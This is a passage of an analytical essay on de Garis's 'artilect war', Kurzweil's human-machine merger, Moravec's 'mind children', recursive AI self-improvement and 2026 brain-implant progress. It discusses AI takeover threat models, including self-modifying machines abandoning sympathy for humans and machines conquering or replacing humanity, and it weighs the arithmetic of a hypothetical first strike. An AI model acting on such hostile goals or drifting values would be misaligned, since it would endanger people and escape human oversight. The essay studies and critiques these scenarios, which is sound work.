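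Vinge's suspicion that the start of a runaway could surprise the researchers involved has some theoretical support. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model with a "reproduction number", similar to the one epidemiologists use for a disease. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a greater amount of further improvement, and the effects grow from one development cycle to the next. An AI company could cross this threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate, just as an epidemic can begin to spread while there are still few cases. Fast progress can also occur below the threshold, for instance when companies spend more on computers.

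Charts of AI ability alone therefore can't show whether a runaway has begun. METR says companies released useful data in the first half of 2026, including in the system cards for Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which are reports on tests and risks that developers publish with their models. Cunningham and colleagues ask each company for more specific figures, such as how fast its algorithms improve, how it splits its research budget between people and computers, and what share of its technical advances AI produces.

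## De Garis's account of a war over building superior machines

De Garis expected people to see superhuman machines coming for decades and to fight each other over whether to build them, whereas Vinge feared the machines would arrive too suddenly for anyone to respond. De Garis called this conflict the "artilect war" and expected it to start before the machines arrived or just as they did. In a book-length manuscript of 2001, he distinguished it from a "species dominance war" between humans and the machines, which he thought humans could not win. He therefore expected some people to prefer fighting other humans first, while they still had a chance of winning.

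### From two camps to three

In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, written in May 1989, de Garis (1990) compared AI researchers with the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom thought hard about the consequences when their colleagues first split the uranium atom. People control a bomb because it has no intelligence, but an artilect might turn against them.

De Garis didn't deny that engineers could build fairly intelligent machines that always obey, but he worried about a machine that experiments on its own design and keeps the changes that work. A mind needs standards to decide what works, and nothing else in the mind judges the highest ones. If an artilect changes those too, he thought, the only test left may be survival, as in biology. An artilect that started out sympathetic to humans could lose that sympathy as it changed itself, and might then respond to a shortage of materials by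 getting rid of the species that used the most. Humans couldn't rule this out, because they wouldn't be intelligent enough to predict what each change would do.

This is a good argument that nobody could guarantee an artilect's attitudes, but it doesn't show that those attitudes would become hostile. An artilect might refuse to change its top-level standards, because the change would look like a mistake by its existing standards. The uncertainty is enough for de Garis's purposes, since the war he predicted is about whether to accept a risk.

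By 2001 de Garis had another reason, from his own laboratory work, to expect unpredictable machines. He made random changes to circuits, tested the results and kept the best, usually without trying to understand how they worked. He thought this was the only way engineers could build something as complex as a brain. People who wanted artilects might offer to test them in the factory, but their opponents would reply that the tests could go wrong. Developers of today's AI systems use different training methods but also struggle to explain how their systems work.

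The 1989 essay describes two camps. The Cosmists want to let artilects evolve freely, and the "Terras", whom de Garis later renamed Terrans, want humans to remain dominant on Earth. He expected a bitter conflict on "a planetary and military scale" but gave no death toll. As a possible way out, he suggested that space technology might allow whole populations of Cosmist scientists to move to a distant planet, build their artilects there and live with the consequences. He saw that this plan had a weakness, since the artilects could come back.

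Twelve years later, de Garis no longer thought the war could be avoided. "I see no way out of a gigadeath artilect war," he wrote in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), where "gigadeath" is his word for billions of deaths. The manuscript from the same year discusses the Cyborgs, people who add artilect components to their own brains, mainly as a complication. His 2008 paper, which covers the subject of his 2005 book more briefly, treats them as a separate camp.

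### Why Terrans would count Cyborgs as enemies

The Cyborgs hope to prevent the war by having everyone gradually become an artilect, which would leave no unmodified humans to fear artilects. De Garis called this naive because it would work only if everybody changed at the same rate. People in rich countries could afford implants sooner, and millions of others would find the idea repulsive.

De Garis argued that Terrans would see an advanced Cyborg as an "artilect in human disguise". He estimated from switching rates that an implant of a few cubic millimetres would have vastly more computing power than the brain around it, so nearly all of the Cyborg's thinking would take place in the implant. He imagined a mother who has such an implant put into her newborn baby, and wrote that in a sense she has killed the child, because almost nothing that goes on in its head is human any more. Since nobody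 could see the implant from outside, Terrans would also have to wonder whether each person they met was a Cyborg. De Garis therefore expected the spread of Cyborgs to bring the war closer.

The argument assumes that an implant's share of the switching equals its share of the person. A calculator does arithmetic far faster than its owner, but it doesn't take over the owner's mind. De Garis is more convincing about fear, because Terrans could fear people with implants even if the implants changed very little. But he also accepted that billions of people might experiment with becoming Cyborgs. Many Terrans would then have Cyborgs in the family and would be harder to persuade that Cyborgs were enemies.

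### From household robots to war

The 2008 paper gives the path to war as a sequence, which comes down to six steps:

1. Household robots and other products with artificial brains become more intelligent every year, and the companies that make them grow into the world's largest industry.
2. Their owners notice that the gap between humans and machines is closing, and the debate spreads from specialists to the public.
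3. Cosmist, Terran and Cyborg political parties form.
4. Alarm turns to panic. People assassinate the heads of artificial-brain companies and burn or sabotage robot factories.
5. The Terrans seize the world government that de Garis expected by the middle of the century, and start killing Cosmists and Cyborgs. They plan to kill millions.
6. The Cosmists have followed the Terrans' arguments and armed themselves. They strike back at once, and billions of people die.

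The 2001 manuscript replaces the coup with a longer political story. An accident or a crime by machines, such as a household robot poisoning its owners, turns the public against the machines, and the United Nations tries to ban artilects above a safe level of intelligence. Some countries refuse at first because their economies depend on the industry; de Garis's example is Japan. Terran countries respond with trade embargoes and spy on their own researchers, and eventually every government adopts the ban.

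The remaining Cosmists then form a secret society. A few hundred move to an asteroid, pretending to be a mining company or perhaps a religious order, and work on artilects and weapons. The weapons have to be small enough to hide, so they might be artificial plagues that destroy brains, or tiny self-copying machines that eat all the plants on Earth. When the Terrans discover the colony, each side threatens to destroy the other. De Garis offered this only as an example. He thought the details mattered little because most routes would end in a major war. He also thought that if the Terrans won, new Cosmists would try again until they succeeded.

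Hal Finney's *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (1997) points out that de Garis's account closely resembles Moravec's forecast, since in both the machines that surpass humans develop in space, away from an Earth that restricts them. Moravec expected a period of stability in which the machines left Earth alone while their abilities matured. De Garis instead expected the Terrans to chase the Cosmists into space and try to destroy them, which would force the Cosmists to develop weapons as fast as possible.

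Moravec and de Garis disagreed about whether people on Earth would act on a distant danger. Moravec's voters let the space economy grow. But if that economy needs seventy years to catch up with Earth's, as in the earlier example, anyone who wants to stop it has a reason to act early, which is how de Garis's Terrans reason.

The war also depends on machines improving slowly enough. De Garis defined "climbing time" as the period between the first signs of intelligence in machines and the point when their intelligence shoots upwards. If this took less than about five years, he thought, the political conflict wouldn't have time to develop and there would be no artilect war. He expected at least ten years, because researchers would have to work out the human brain piece by piece. Vinge's runaway over days or weeks would therefore prevent de Garis's war, unless the machines improved slowly for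 years beforehand.

### When would a first strike save lives?

The Terrans believe they have limited time to act. De Garis gave them at least an even chance against the Cosmists but none against advanced artilects. The Cosmists could promise not to build any, but the Terrans would have little reason to believe them, because a few hundred people working in secret might be enough to build one. This is the strongest part of his argument, because two sides that would both prefer peace can still end up at war if neither can trust the other to keep an agreement.

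Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has 8 billion people and a first strike leads to a war that kills 2 billion. Let *p* be the probability that artilects kill everyone if somebody builds them. Waiting then costs 8*p* billion lives on average, so a strike that is certain to stop artilects for good minimises expected deaths only if

2 < 8*p*, which means that *p* is above 25%.

The threshold depends heavily on retaliation. If the Terrans could stop artilects by killing 10 million people, as they might hope, a strike would reduce expected deaths whenever *p* was above about 0.1%. A war that killed 4 billion would raise the threshold to 50%. The Cosmists' weapons should therefore discourage a strike, but only if the Terrans know about them, and in the 2001 scenario the Cosmists keep them secret until someone discovers the colony. If the Cosmists expect an attack, they also have a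 reason to attack first.

A strike might also fail. If it has probability *s* of stopping artilects permanently, the 6 billion survivors still face the original danger whenever it doesn't. Striking is then better only if

2 + 6*p*(1 − *s*) < 8*p*, which means that *p* is above 1/(1 + 3*s*).

If the strike has an even chance of success, the threshold for *p* is 40%. If the Cosmists always win in the end, as de Garis predicted, *s* is zero and no value of *p* justifies the strike. His forecast therefore undermines the Terran case for striking, unless the Terrans strike only to gain time.

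Terrans would also have other options. Suppose that *p* is 40%, so that a successful strike looks better than doing nothing:

| Choice (invented numbers, *p* = 40%) | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Let the Cosmists build artilects | 3.2 billion |
| Strike now, certain to succeed | 2 billion |
| Strike now, with an even chance of success | 3.2 billion |
| Wait five years at a 2% risk of extinction, learn whether artilects would be hostile, and strike successfully only if so | About 0.9 billion |
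| Agree on limits that inspectors can check, leaving a 5% risk of extinction | 0.4 billion |

Delay does well here because it avoids a war in the cases where artilects would have been harmless. De Garis would answer that nobody could learn in time whether they were harmless, and that the chance to strike might be gone after five years. He also doubted that governments could enforce limits if people could build artilects in a basement without large or expensive equipment. These objections are reasonable, but they depend on the technology, and Terrans would have to settle them before concluding that they must strike.

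The arithmetic includes only people alive at the time. If future generations also count, extinction is worse and the thresholds fall. For example, treating extinction as equivalent to 80 billion deaths lowers the original 25% threshold to 2.5%.

De Garis wrote that the chance of artilects exterminating humanity "may be remote". If that chance is 1%, waiting would kill 80 million people on average, and the strike would kill 2 billion. His Terrans avoid this comparison by insisting that only zero risk is acceptable. But a war with the weapons he described could also cause human extinction, so striking doesn't reduce the risk to zero.

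De Garis listed eight ways in which humanity might escape catastrophe and rejected all of them as improbable. In one, the artilects lose interest in Earth and leave. In another, Cosmism becomes so unpopular that it dies out. None is a verifiable agreement or a lasting stand-off between the two sides. This omission is surprising because he compared the dispute to the one between capitalism and communism. The United States and the Soviet Union threatened each other with nuclear weapons for four decades, but they signed arms treaties with inspections and never fought a full-scale war against each other.

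De Garis also changed his mind about which side had the better technology. In his main scenario, the Cosmists develop a weapon superior to anything on Earth. But when he considered whether they might escape into deep space, he decided that billions of Terrans would invent something faster and catch them. Each assumption is plausible alone, but each time he chose the one that leads to war.

### How de Garis arrived at billions of deaths

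In the 2008 paper, de Garis based the predicted death toll on a graph of major wars. The graph shows 1 million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War, and 50 to 100 million for the Second. Its fourth point, billions of deaths in the artilect war, is the forecast itself rather than data.

Three wars are too few to give a reliable forecast. The following estimates assume that deaths grow at a constant rate, and they date the past wars to 1810, 1916 and 1942 and the artilect war to 2080. A curve through the Napoleonic Wars and the Second World War predicts 3 to 12 billion deaths, depending on which end of de Garis's range is used for the Second World War. A curve through the two world wars predicts 6 to 500 billion, and the upper figure is about sixty times the number of people now alive.

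The curve also depends on which wars de Garis includes. The Taiping Rebellion in China, which ended in 1864, probably killed at least as many people as he says the First World War did, and including it would flatten the curve considerably. No war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. The world also has about eight times as many people as it had in Napoleon's day, so population growth accounts for some of the increase.

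De Garis also gave inconsistent figures for political deaths in the twentieth century. He put the number at about 200 million in both of his 2001 texts, but at 300 million in 2008, without explaining the change.

A war fought with existing nuclear arsenals could kill billions of people, mostly through famine. That has been true for more than half a century, but no such war has happened. The available weapons determine the maximum number of people a war can kill. To show that a particular war would reach that maximum, de Garis would have to explain why neither side would stop earlier.

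According to an encyclopaedia article, *Hugo de Garis*, the religious studies professor Robert Geraci describes *The Artilect War* as a religious apocalyptic scenario. De Garis himself called Cosmism a religion for scientists and wrote of "a kind of cosmic inevitability" about the rise of the artilect. This religious element may explain why he was so sure of the outcome even though he called the steps leading to it speculation, but it doesn't refute his argument.

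### The votes at his talks

De Garis usually ended his lectures by asking the audience whether humanity should build artilects, even though they might decide to wipe humanity out. He had expected about 10% to say yes, but the share was closer to 50%, ranging from about 40% to 60%. He thought such an even split would make the conflict more bitter.

These votes are weak evidence of opinion in the world at large. People who go to a lecture on godlike machines are probably more interested in them than most, and they had just listened to de Garis, who was a Cosmist at heart and admitted choosing the names of the camps to favour his own side. He gave no count of the votes or the audiences. The question didn't specify how large the risk was, and raising a hand doesn't commit anyone to act, so the votes don't show how many people would kill for their answer.

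De Garis expected most people to side with the Terrans out of fear once the danger became real, so his own scenario doesn't rely on the even split and his Cosmists end up as a few hundred fugitives on an asteroid. If he was right, the votes are poor evidence for the war he described.

The question also leaves out intermediate positions. De Garis argued that people would eventually have to choose between building artilects and not building them. His 2009 debate with J. Storrs Hall, then president of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, offered a similar choice in its title, "Utopia or Artilect War?" (IEET, *Debate on AGI*, 2009). But people can also disagree about when to build such machines, how capable to make them and who should check them. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, commissioned a poll of about 2,000 American adults. Some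 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast development with little regulation. The institute may have chosen its questions to suit its case, but the result suggests that many people would accept a compromise.

De Garis described himself as publicly a Terran and privately a Cosmist, and he suspected that almost everyone had some sympathy with both sides. People with divided sympathies might still fight if they had to choose, but they would also have good reasons to look for a way to avoid the choice.

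### Would people fight for a belief or a country?

The artilect war could happen only if people cared more about whether to build artilects than about their nationality. People have put shared beliefs above nationality before, as in Europe's religious wars and the Russian Civil War. But when states go to war, people often side with their own country instead. Before 1914, Europe's socialist parties promised to oppose a war between their countries, but most of them supported their own governments when it began.

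De Garis knew that national rivalry was a problem for his theory. He expected the American and Chinese militaries to continue their research even if most citizens objected, because neither could let the other get ahead. In 2001 he addressed this by predicting that every country would eventually adopt Terran policies. In 2008 he relied instead on a world government, which the Terrans could seize in a single coup. Without either development, the Terrans would have no army capable of a worldwide purge.

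If national rivalry remains, a different war seems more likely. One country might attack another's laboratories or computers because it fears its rival will get superior machines first. Both governments would be Cosmist in de Garis's terms, fighting over who builds the machines. Such a war could be just as deadly, but persuading the public to accept or reject artilects wouldn't prevent it. It could also start between countries whose citizens all agree about artilects.

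### His steps and the politics of 2025 and 2026

De Garis expected the public debate much too early. In 2001 he thought intellectuals would be arguing vigorously about artilects before 2010. According to *Hugo de Garis on AI* (Danaylov, 2012), he later expected the question to become mainstream by 2014, helped by two planned Hollywood films. The question reached most people only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

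The early steps in de Garis's account have since roughly happened. Many people now use machines that converse better every year, though on phones and laptops rather than through household robots. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. This is a Terran demand, except that the ban would end if those conditions were met. The signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who had worked for Barack Obama.

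The argument over building superior machines doesn't follow existing party lines, and it hasn't produced large new parties. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal to restrict state regulation of AI. Political donors have taken sides more clearly. In August 2025 technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a fund of more than $100 million for candidates who favour light regulation, and a rival group, Public First, formed later that year to support stricter rules. But both groups are arguing about regulation, a much narrower question than whether humans should give up their place as the dominant species.

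The companies don't fit neatly into de Garis's camps either. Anthropic, for instance, is developing the kind of AI whose self-improvement it warns about. De Garis likewise built artificial brains while lecturing about the danger.

The violence de Garis predicted has so far not occurred on the scale he expected. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after a threat it linked to a former member of a group opposed to AI development. The threat was serious, but it was far from an organised campaign of assassination and arson. As of October 2026, no government has banned AI above a fixed level of intelligence, and there is no world government for the Terrans to seize.

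De Garis would not have expected those later steps yet, since he predicted that the climbing time would start no earlier than 2030 and that the war would come in the second half of the century. But if ChatGPT counts as the first sign of intelligence in machines, the climbing time began in November 2022 and his five-year minimum ends in November 2027. If a runaway begins before then, people will, by his reasoning, have had too little time to organise a war over whether to build artilects.

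## Kurzweil's account of humans merging with machines

De Garis treated the Cyborgs as one of three camps and called their plan to merge with machines naive. Kurzweil expected almost everyone to follow that plan, in steps so small that few people would object to any of them. He thought most people would be partly machine by the time machines were far more intelligent than unaltered humans, so he saw no reason for two sides to form.

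### From brain scans to mostly artificial minds

The sequence starts with scanning the brain from inside, because Kurzweil thought a scanner could record it in enough detail if its tip were right next to the cells. Nanobots, robots about as big as a blood cell, would travel through every capillary in the brain and pool their data over a wireless network. In an interview with Zacks (2000), in *The Story of the 21st Century*, he said that every part of this was already feasible except the size and the cost. Technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade, so he expected the right size within thirty years. At that rate, lengths would shrink by 5.6³, or about 176 times, in thirty years, which would reduce a device 1.3 millimetres across to the size of a red blood cell. This calculation leaves out how to power and steer billions of such devices, and how the body would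 react to them.

Nanobots would also connect the brain to computers. Kurzweil's *Merging Human and Machine* (2000) presents a timeline he drew up for a conference talk. In it, people in 2029 can get implants that improve their sight, hearing, memory and reasoning, and nanobots supply virtual reality from within the nervous system. Kurzweil told Computerwoche that the nanobots could block the signals from a person's senses and replace them with those the virtual place would produce.

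In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) expected machine parts in the brain to improve as quickly as other computers. Their power would at least double every year while the biological part stayed the same, so most of a person's thinking would eventually take place in the machine part. In his earlier timeline, people who exist only as software vastly outnumber those who still use neurons by 2099, and no clear distinction remains between humans and computers.

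| Step | Date given in 1999 or 2000 | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the brain | Full scan of one person's brain by 2029, routine by 2040 | Working models of every brain region by the mid-2020s (2005) |
| Human-level machines | 2029 | 2029 (2005 and 2024) |
| Implants that improve healthy brains | Most people have them in the 2020s | Nanobots link the brain to the cloud in the 2030s (2024) |
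| Mostly non-biological minds | By 2099 | 2030s (2005) |
| The Singularity | No date | 2045 (2005 and 2024) |
| No clear line between human and machine | By 2099 | After the Singularity of 2045 (2005) |

Kurzweil has kept to his two best-known predictions: human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a critical chapter about him, reports that he has given these dates repeatedly. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, a review of *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), finds him more confident than ever about the Singularity.

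Kurzweil's dates for changes to people have moved more. In 1999 he told The Christian Science Monitor, in *'Human' machines*, that most people would have neural implants in the 2020s, but his 2024 book puts the link between brain and cloud in the 2030s. He now expects the clear line between human and machine to disappear sooner, some time after 2045 rather than by 2099. That change may be smaller than it looks, because his first timeline jumps straight from 2049 to 2099. The mid-2020s have passed, and neuroscientists still don't have working models of every brain region.

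Kurzweil seems to have lowered his estimate of how much merging with machines will increase human intelligence. He told Qualcomm (2012) that the non-biological part of human intelligence would be a billion times greater than the biological part. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* episode, he said he expected people to multiply their intelligence many millions of times by 2045.

### Why merger would leave nobody to conquer

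Kurzweil's case against a machine takeover comes down to four steps:

1. Machines will become far more intelligent than unaided humans.
2. People will add these machines to their own bodies and brains.
3. The most intelligent beings will therefore be people.
4. A conquest needs a separate party to do the conquering, so machines can't conquer humanity.

He also claimed more broadly that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological". This includes machines that were never part of anyone's brain, because human civilisation will have produced them. The prologue to *The Age of Spiritual Machines* predicts that humans will stop being the most intelligent beings on the planet within a century, then takes the prediction back because its truth "depends on how we define human".

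If "human" includes every intelligent machine, as Kurzweil uses the word, then by definition humans can't lose to machines. But this definition doesn't make the people alive today any less likely to lose their income, their votes or their lives to those machines.

Step 4 has a gap even without the broad definition, since humans can conquer other humans, as the Spanish conquered the Aztecs. If one country's citizens merged with machines ten years before everyone else, they could dominate the rest without any machine turning against its owner. Kurzweil accepted part of this, writing that the Singularity would "amplify the ability to act on our destructive inclinations". He also said, in a Q&A on the website of *The Singularity Is Near*, that the civilisation with the most advanced technology prevails.

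Merging with machines can therefore prevent a conquest only if people keep control of what they add to themselves and most of them can merge before anyone or anything else gets far ahead.

### The shrinking biological part

Suppose that a person's machine part starts with a thousandth of the computing power of their brain and doubles every year. After *t* years the biological share of the total is

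1/(1 + 0.001 × 2^*t*).

| Years (illustration only) | Power of the machine part, if the brain is 1 | Biological share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 10 | 1.02 | 49% |
| 15 | 33 | 3% |
| 20 | 1,049 | 0.1% |
| 30 | 1.1 million | 0.0001% |

The person might hardly notice the machine part for the first five years, but ten years later it would do almost all the computing. Slower progress would only delay this. If the machine part's capacity doubled every eighteen months, roughly as fast as computing power grew between 2000 and 2025, the biological share would fall to 0.1% after thirty years instead of twenty.

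But the part of a mind that does little of the computing can still have much of the control. The hypothalamus weighs about four grams, or 0.3% of the brain, yet a good deal of the rest of the brain's activity goes toward satisfying the drives it helps to regulate, such as hunger and thirst. The biological part of a merged mind could likewise choose the goals while the machine part works out how to reach them.

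The problem with this arrangement is speed. Kurzweil estimated that even with the circuits of 2004, a machine built like a brain would think at least a million times faster than a human, the same difference as in Vinge's example. Someone who insisted on approving each decision would waste most of that speed and lose out to people who let their machine part decide. Moravec's uploaded humans gave up their humanity in much the same way, by making a series of purchases that each seemed sensible.

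Kurzweil didn't mind that the biological part would become negligible. He calls himself a "patternist" because he thinks a person is a pattern of information. The particles in a body change within weeks, but the pattern continues, so someone who gradually acquires machine parts remains the same person.

Even if Kurzweil is right that people remain themselves as they merge with machines, their values could still change, as people's values do over a lifetime. Someone who is 99.9% machine might lose interest in unaltered humans, and the danger to those humans depends on what merged people want, whoever they used to be.

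Kurzweil himself had doubts about copying. He told Zacks to imagine a scanned copy of Kurzweil arriving one morning and announcing that the old Ray was no longer needed. Kurzweil said he would wish the copy well and probably envy it, but he would still be in his old body and hadn't worked out how to transfer himself out of it. If the copy is somebody else, scanning creates a separate, more capable being, which merging was supposed to avoid. His argument against machine conquest therefore works only for gradual change, yet his picture of 2099 includes huge numbers of people who exist only as software.

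### AI before implants

In 1999 Kurzweil expected implants and human-level machines to arrive at about the same time. The dates in his 2024 book put human-level AI some years before people can merge with it.

Kurzweil's notes for a debate, The Kurzweil Library's *Arguments for a Green AND Gray Future*, give the same order of events. He predicted that machines would pass the total power of all human brains, which doesn't grow, in the 2020s, but he didn't expect the machine part of people's own minds to predominate until the 2030s.

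Kurzweil's view of the market also suggests that separate machines will come first. He told Zacks that whenever anyone builds a slightly more intelligent machine, "it takes over the market". A company can deliver a new AI program to millions of customers in a day, whereas an implant needs clinical trials and then an operation on each customer, so a company that didn't wait for implants would have an advantage over its competitors.

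People who merged late could connect to the best AI available instead of building their own. But that AI would already have its goals, and if it were hostile, connecting to it would give it access to their brains. They would need to know the AI was safe before merging, so they couldn't rely on merger to make it safe.

A questioner on the website for Kurzweil's book asked him what would protect people from a "pathological" AI, and he answered that protection would have to come from a more intelligent AI. The questioner then asked what would happen if that AI was unfriendly too. Kurzweil referred to a strategy in his book, which relies partly on AI sharing human values because it will be inside human bodies and brains. This might work after people have merged with AI, but it offers no protection in the years before that.

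### What brain implants can do in 2026

Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, is the best-known developer of brain-computer interfaces. According to Vance in *The Merge*, Musk thinks humans and machines may become one. The company's first product has the more modest purpose of letting paralysed people control computers and other devices.

A surgical robot stitches 64 fine threads into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. As the user tries to move a hand, software learns which brain activity goes with which intended movement and moves a cursor to match. After a few minutes, the user no longer has to think about the hand.

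Reuters reported that Neuralink had 21 trial participants in January 2026, up from 12 in September 2025. In May surgeons operated on the 26th recipient, a former Vancouver police sergeant with the motor neurone disease ALS, according to Teslarati's *Police sergeant recounts his Neuralink journey with Elon Musk's brain chip*. Neuralink gets the most money and attention, but Neurotech Reports' *BCI Competitors Race to Rack Up Human Participants* (2025) placed it well behind older companies in number of people implanted.

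Developers measure the speed of a brain-computer connection in bits per second, where one bit is enough for a yes-or-no choice. The Neuralink figures below come from Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which collects Neuralink's own announcements. The other two results come from the website of Paradromics, a competitor, specifically *Preclinical Research and Neural Signal Stability* and a second page about the company's benchmark.

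| User or test | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Able-bodied person with a mouse | 8 to 10 bits per second | Neuralink's figure |
| Neuralink participant called Nick | Over 10 bits per second in his first week | Neuralink's report |
| Neuralink participants typing with imagined fingers | Up to 40 words a minute | Neuralink's report |
| Man with ALS using a BrainGate speech implant | Over 99% of words correct, during nearly two years at home | Study in *Nature Medicine*, as Paradromics describes it |
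| Paradromics' Connexus implant | Over 200 bits per second | Company benchmark, not a patient trial |

These results matter a great deal to people who can't move or speak, but an implant that works about as well as a mouse doesn't enhance someone who can already use a mouse. Ten bits per second is a tenth of the rate Vinge suggested for stroke patients and a hundred-thousandth of his estimate for a connection to the optic nerve. If the rate doubled every year, it would take about seventeen years to reach the optic nerve figure, and a few developers' reports aren't enough evidence that it will double that fast.

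Neuralink's implant also works mostly in one direction, from the brain to the computer. The implants Kurzweil envisions would have to send information back and help with memory and reasoning. Some devices do send signals into the nervous system, and in his Edge talk he cited cochlear implants for deaf people and implants for Parkinson's disease as early examples, but these restore lost abilities. Noema described nanobot experiments in cockroaches and mice from about a decade ago, but nobody has yet put working nanobots into a human brain.

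Neuralink's devices are becoming more versatile. 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company showed a participant steering an electric wheelchair. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that the company has recorded more than 50,000 hours of brain activity from participants. In one experiment, engineers adapted software trained on one participant's brain to another's by changing only 1% of its settings, and the adapted software worked better than the second participant's existing software. This supports Kurzweil's expectation that improvements to the machine part can spread like other software, although each new user still needs surgery.

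CHIP's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) describes a test that is the closest thing so far to Kurzweil's link between brain and AI. A man who can no longer speak used his implant to give commands to Grok, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer. He also phoned his wife, and a synthetic voice spoke the words he intended. Neuralink has tried these functions with only one person and has published no figures for their speed or accuracy. Grok also remains a separate program that does its reasoning outside the man's head, and he gives it instructions as other people do by typing.

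So far, AI has arrived before the merger Kurzweil describes. Hundreds of millions of people already use AI systems that run on ordinary computers and phones, while no regulator has approved a Neuralink device for general use. Kurzweil sees phones and pacemakers as early stages of the merger, and in a loose sense they are. But a phone doesn't make its owner as intelligent as the AI it connects to, so the AI remains separate from the person.

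### People who refuse

In Kurzweil's picture of 2099, humans without implants are a small minority and can't meaningfully take part in conversations with people who have them. If each software person has a vote, humans without implants will lose any election in which the two groups disagree, and software people could add voters by copying themselves.

*The Singularity Is Near* predicts a comfortable life for unaltered humans. It says superhuman minds will seem to them like "devoted servants" and will need only a trivial part of their power to meet human needs. Molly, an invented character from 2004, argues in the book with Kurzweil and with George, a machine from 2048. When George says that machines feel reverence for their biological heritage, Molly concludes that she will be a "revered pet". Kurzweil compares preserving biological people to preserving the rainforest, and Molly points out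 that humans have preserved the rainforest badly.

Kurzweil is optimistic because machines would need few resources to be kind to humans. The whole biosphere contains less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system, so the machines would gain almost nothing by using it. This removes one motive for harming humans, but it doesn't give the machines a reason to protect them. People often destroy anthills when they build roads, though they want nothing from the ants. Unaltered humans would depend on the goodwill of much stronger beings, as they do in Moravec's account. Some of those beings would be former neighbours who had merged with machines, so for unaltered humans, merger would create a new division rather than remove one.

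It's also unclear how free people would be to refuse to merge. Kurzweil told Cavalier and Leahy (2009) that people won't be able to follow technological change "unless you merge" with the machines. A person who wanted a job or a say in politics might then need an implant, as people now need a bank account. Kurzweil's character Molly expects "a lot of pressure to go over to the other side".

Others might want implants but be unable to afford them. Kurzweil replied that the price of information technology halves every year. New products reach the rich first, when they hardly work, and everyone else later, when they are good and cheap. He estimated in 2005 that this delay was about ten years, and expected it to shrink to five by 2015 and two or three by 2025. His best example was AIDS drugs, whose annual cost per patient had fallen from tens of thousands of dollars to about a hundred in poor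 countries.

Delay would matter more with implants than with most products, because their power doubles every year. Someone ten years behind would have implants about a thousand times weaker than the newest ones. Implants five years behind would be 32 times weaker, and those three years behind would be eight times weaker. Shorter delays would therefore help a lot, but the poor would stay behind for as long as the doubling continued. Implant prices might also fall more slowly than computer prices, since part of the cost is surgery.

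Asked about religious and political objections, Kurzweil said that people had objected to the plough too. He said the Singularity would come through "a great many small steps, each seemingly benign and modest in scope". This is a good reply to de Garis, because the war he predicts requires a moment when people have to choose a side. A memory implant might go first to people with dementia, then to people with mild memory loss, and then to students before an exam. Terrans would find it hard to agree on which of these uses justified a war.

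But a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result that most people would have rejected at the start, and in this case nobody would ever ask them about the result as a whole. The first steps have been easy to accept, since few people would object to an implant that lets a man phone his wife after losing his speech. Serious opposition is more likely once healthy people start to buy implants.

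## Whether being replaced by machines would be a loss

Kurzweil hoped that people would avoid being replaced by becoming machines themselves. Moravec expected machines to replace people and thought this was good news. When Platt suggested that robots might bring about humanity's demise, Moravec answered, "But I don't consider it a demise." Kurzweil and Moravec disagreed about what makes humanity worth keeping, and better evidence about computers can't settle that question.

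### Robots as children

Moravec called intelligent machines "mind children", and meant it almost literally. In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) described human DNA as a tape of about a billion bits that natural selection took at least three billion years to write. Learning is a faster kind of evolution, and culture passes on what people learn. Moravec wrote that DNA would be "out of a job" once robots could do everything essential that humans do, because culture could then continue without human genes.

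His argument has five steps:

1. The most valuable part of humanity is its minds and culture, not its genes.
2. Robots will inherit that part, because people will build and teach them.
3. Robots will develop it further and keep it going for longer than people could.
4. Parents don't think it a tragedy when their children surpass and outlive them.
5. So people shouldn't think it a tragedy if robots surpass and outlive humanity.

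In support of step 3, Moravec told Platt that sooner or later a meteor, an incurable disease or a change in the Sun would defeat biological humans. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he concluded that people should give the machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He thought people could probably arrange a comfortable retirement first, since some children can be persuaded to look after elderly parents.

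Step 2 looks more plausible now than it did then, because today's AI systems learn largely from human writing. But a system can know a culture without sharing its values. Moravec himself expected competition among machines to remove human traits that gave them no advantage.

Step 4 is the weakest. Children don't normally cause their parents' deaths, and parents who die leave other humans behind. The comparison works best if people stop having biological children and live out their lives. If nobody had more children, the last people would die about a century later. If every couple had one child, the population would halve each generation, and 8 billion people would take about 33 generations, or a thousand years, to dwindle to one. But Moravec expected the takeover to be "swift and painless", and a swift takeover would cut short the lives of people already alive.

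Moravec's answer was that far more powerful machines could work out the past from the present and re-create everyone who had died, so people were more likely to be resurrected by robots than by their biological children. Penrose (1990), a mathematician and physicist, called this "a total misconception" in *Matter Over Mind*, a review of *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books. He argued that no increase in computing power would make such resurrection possible and that nobody could know the physical state of the world accurately enough.

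### Minsky's route through medicine

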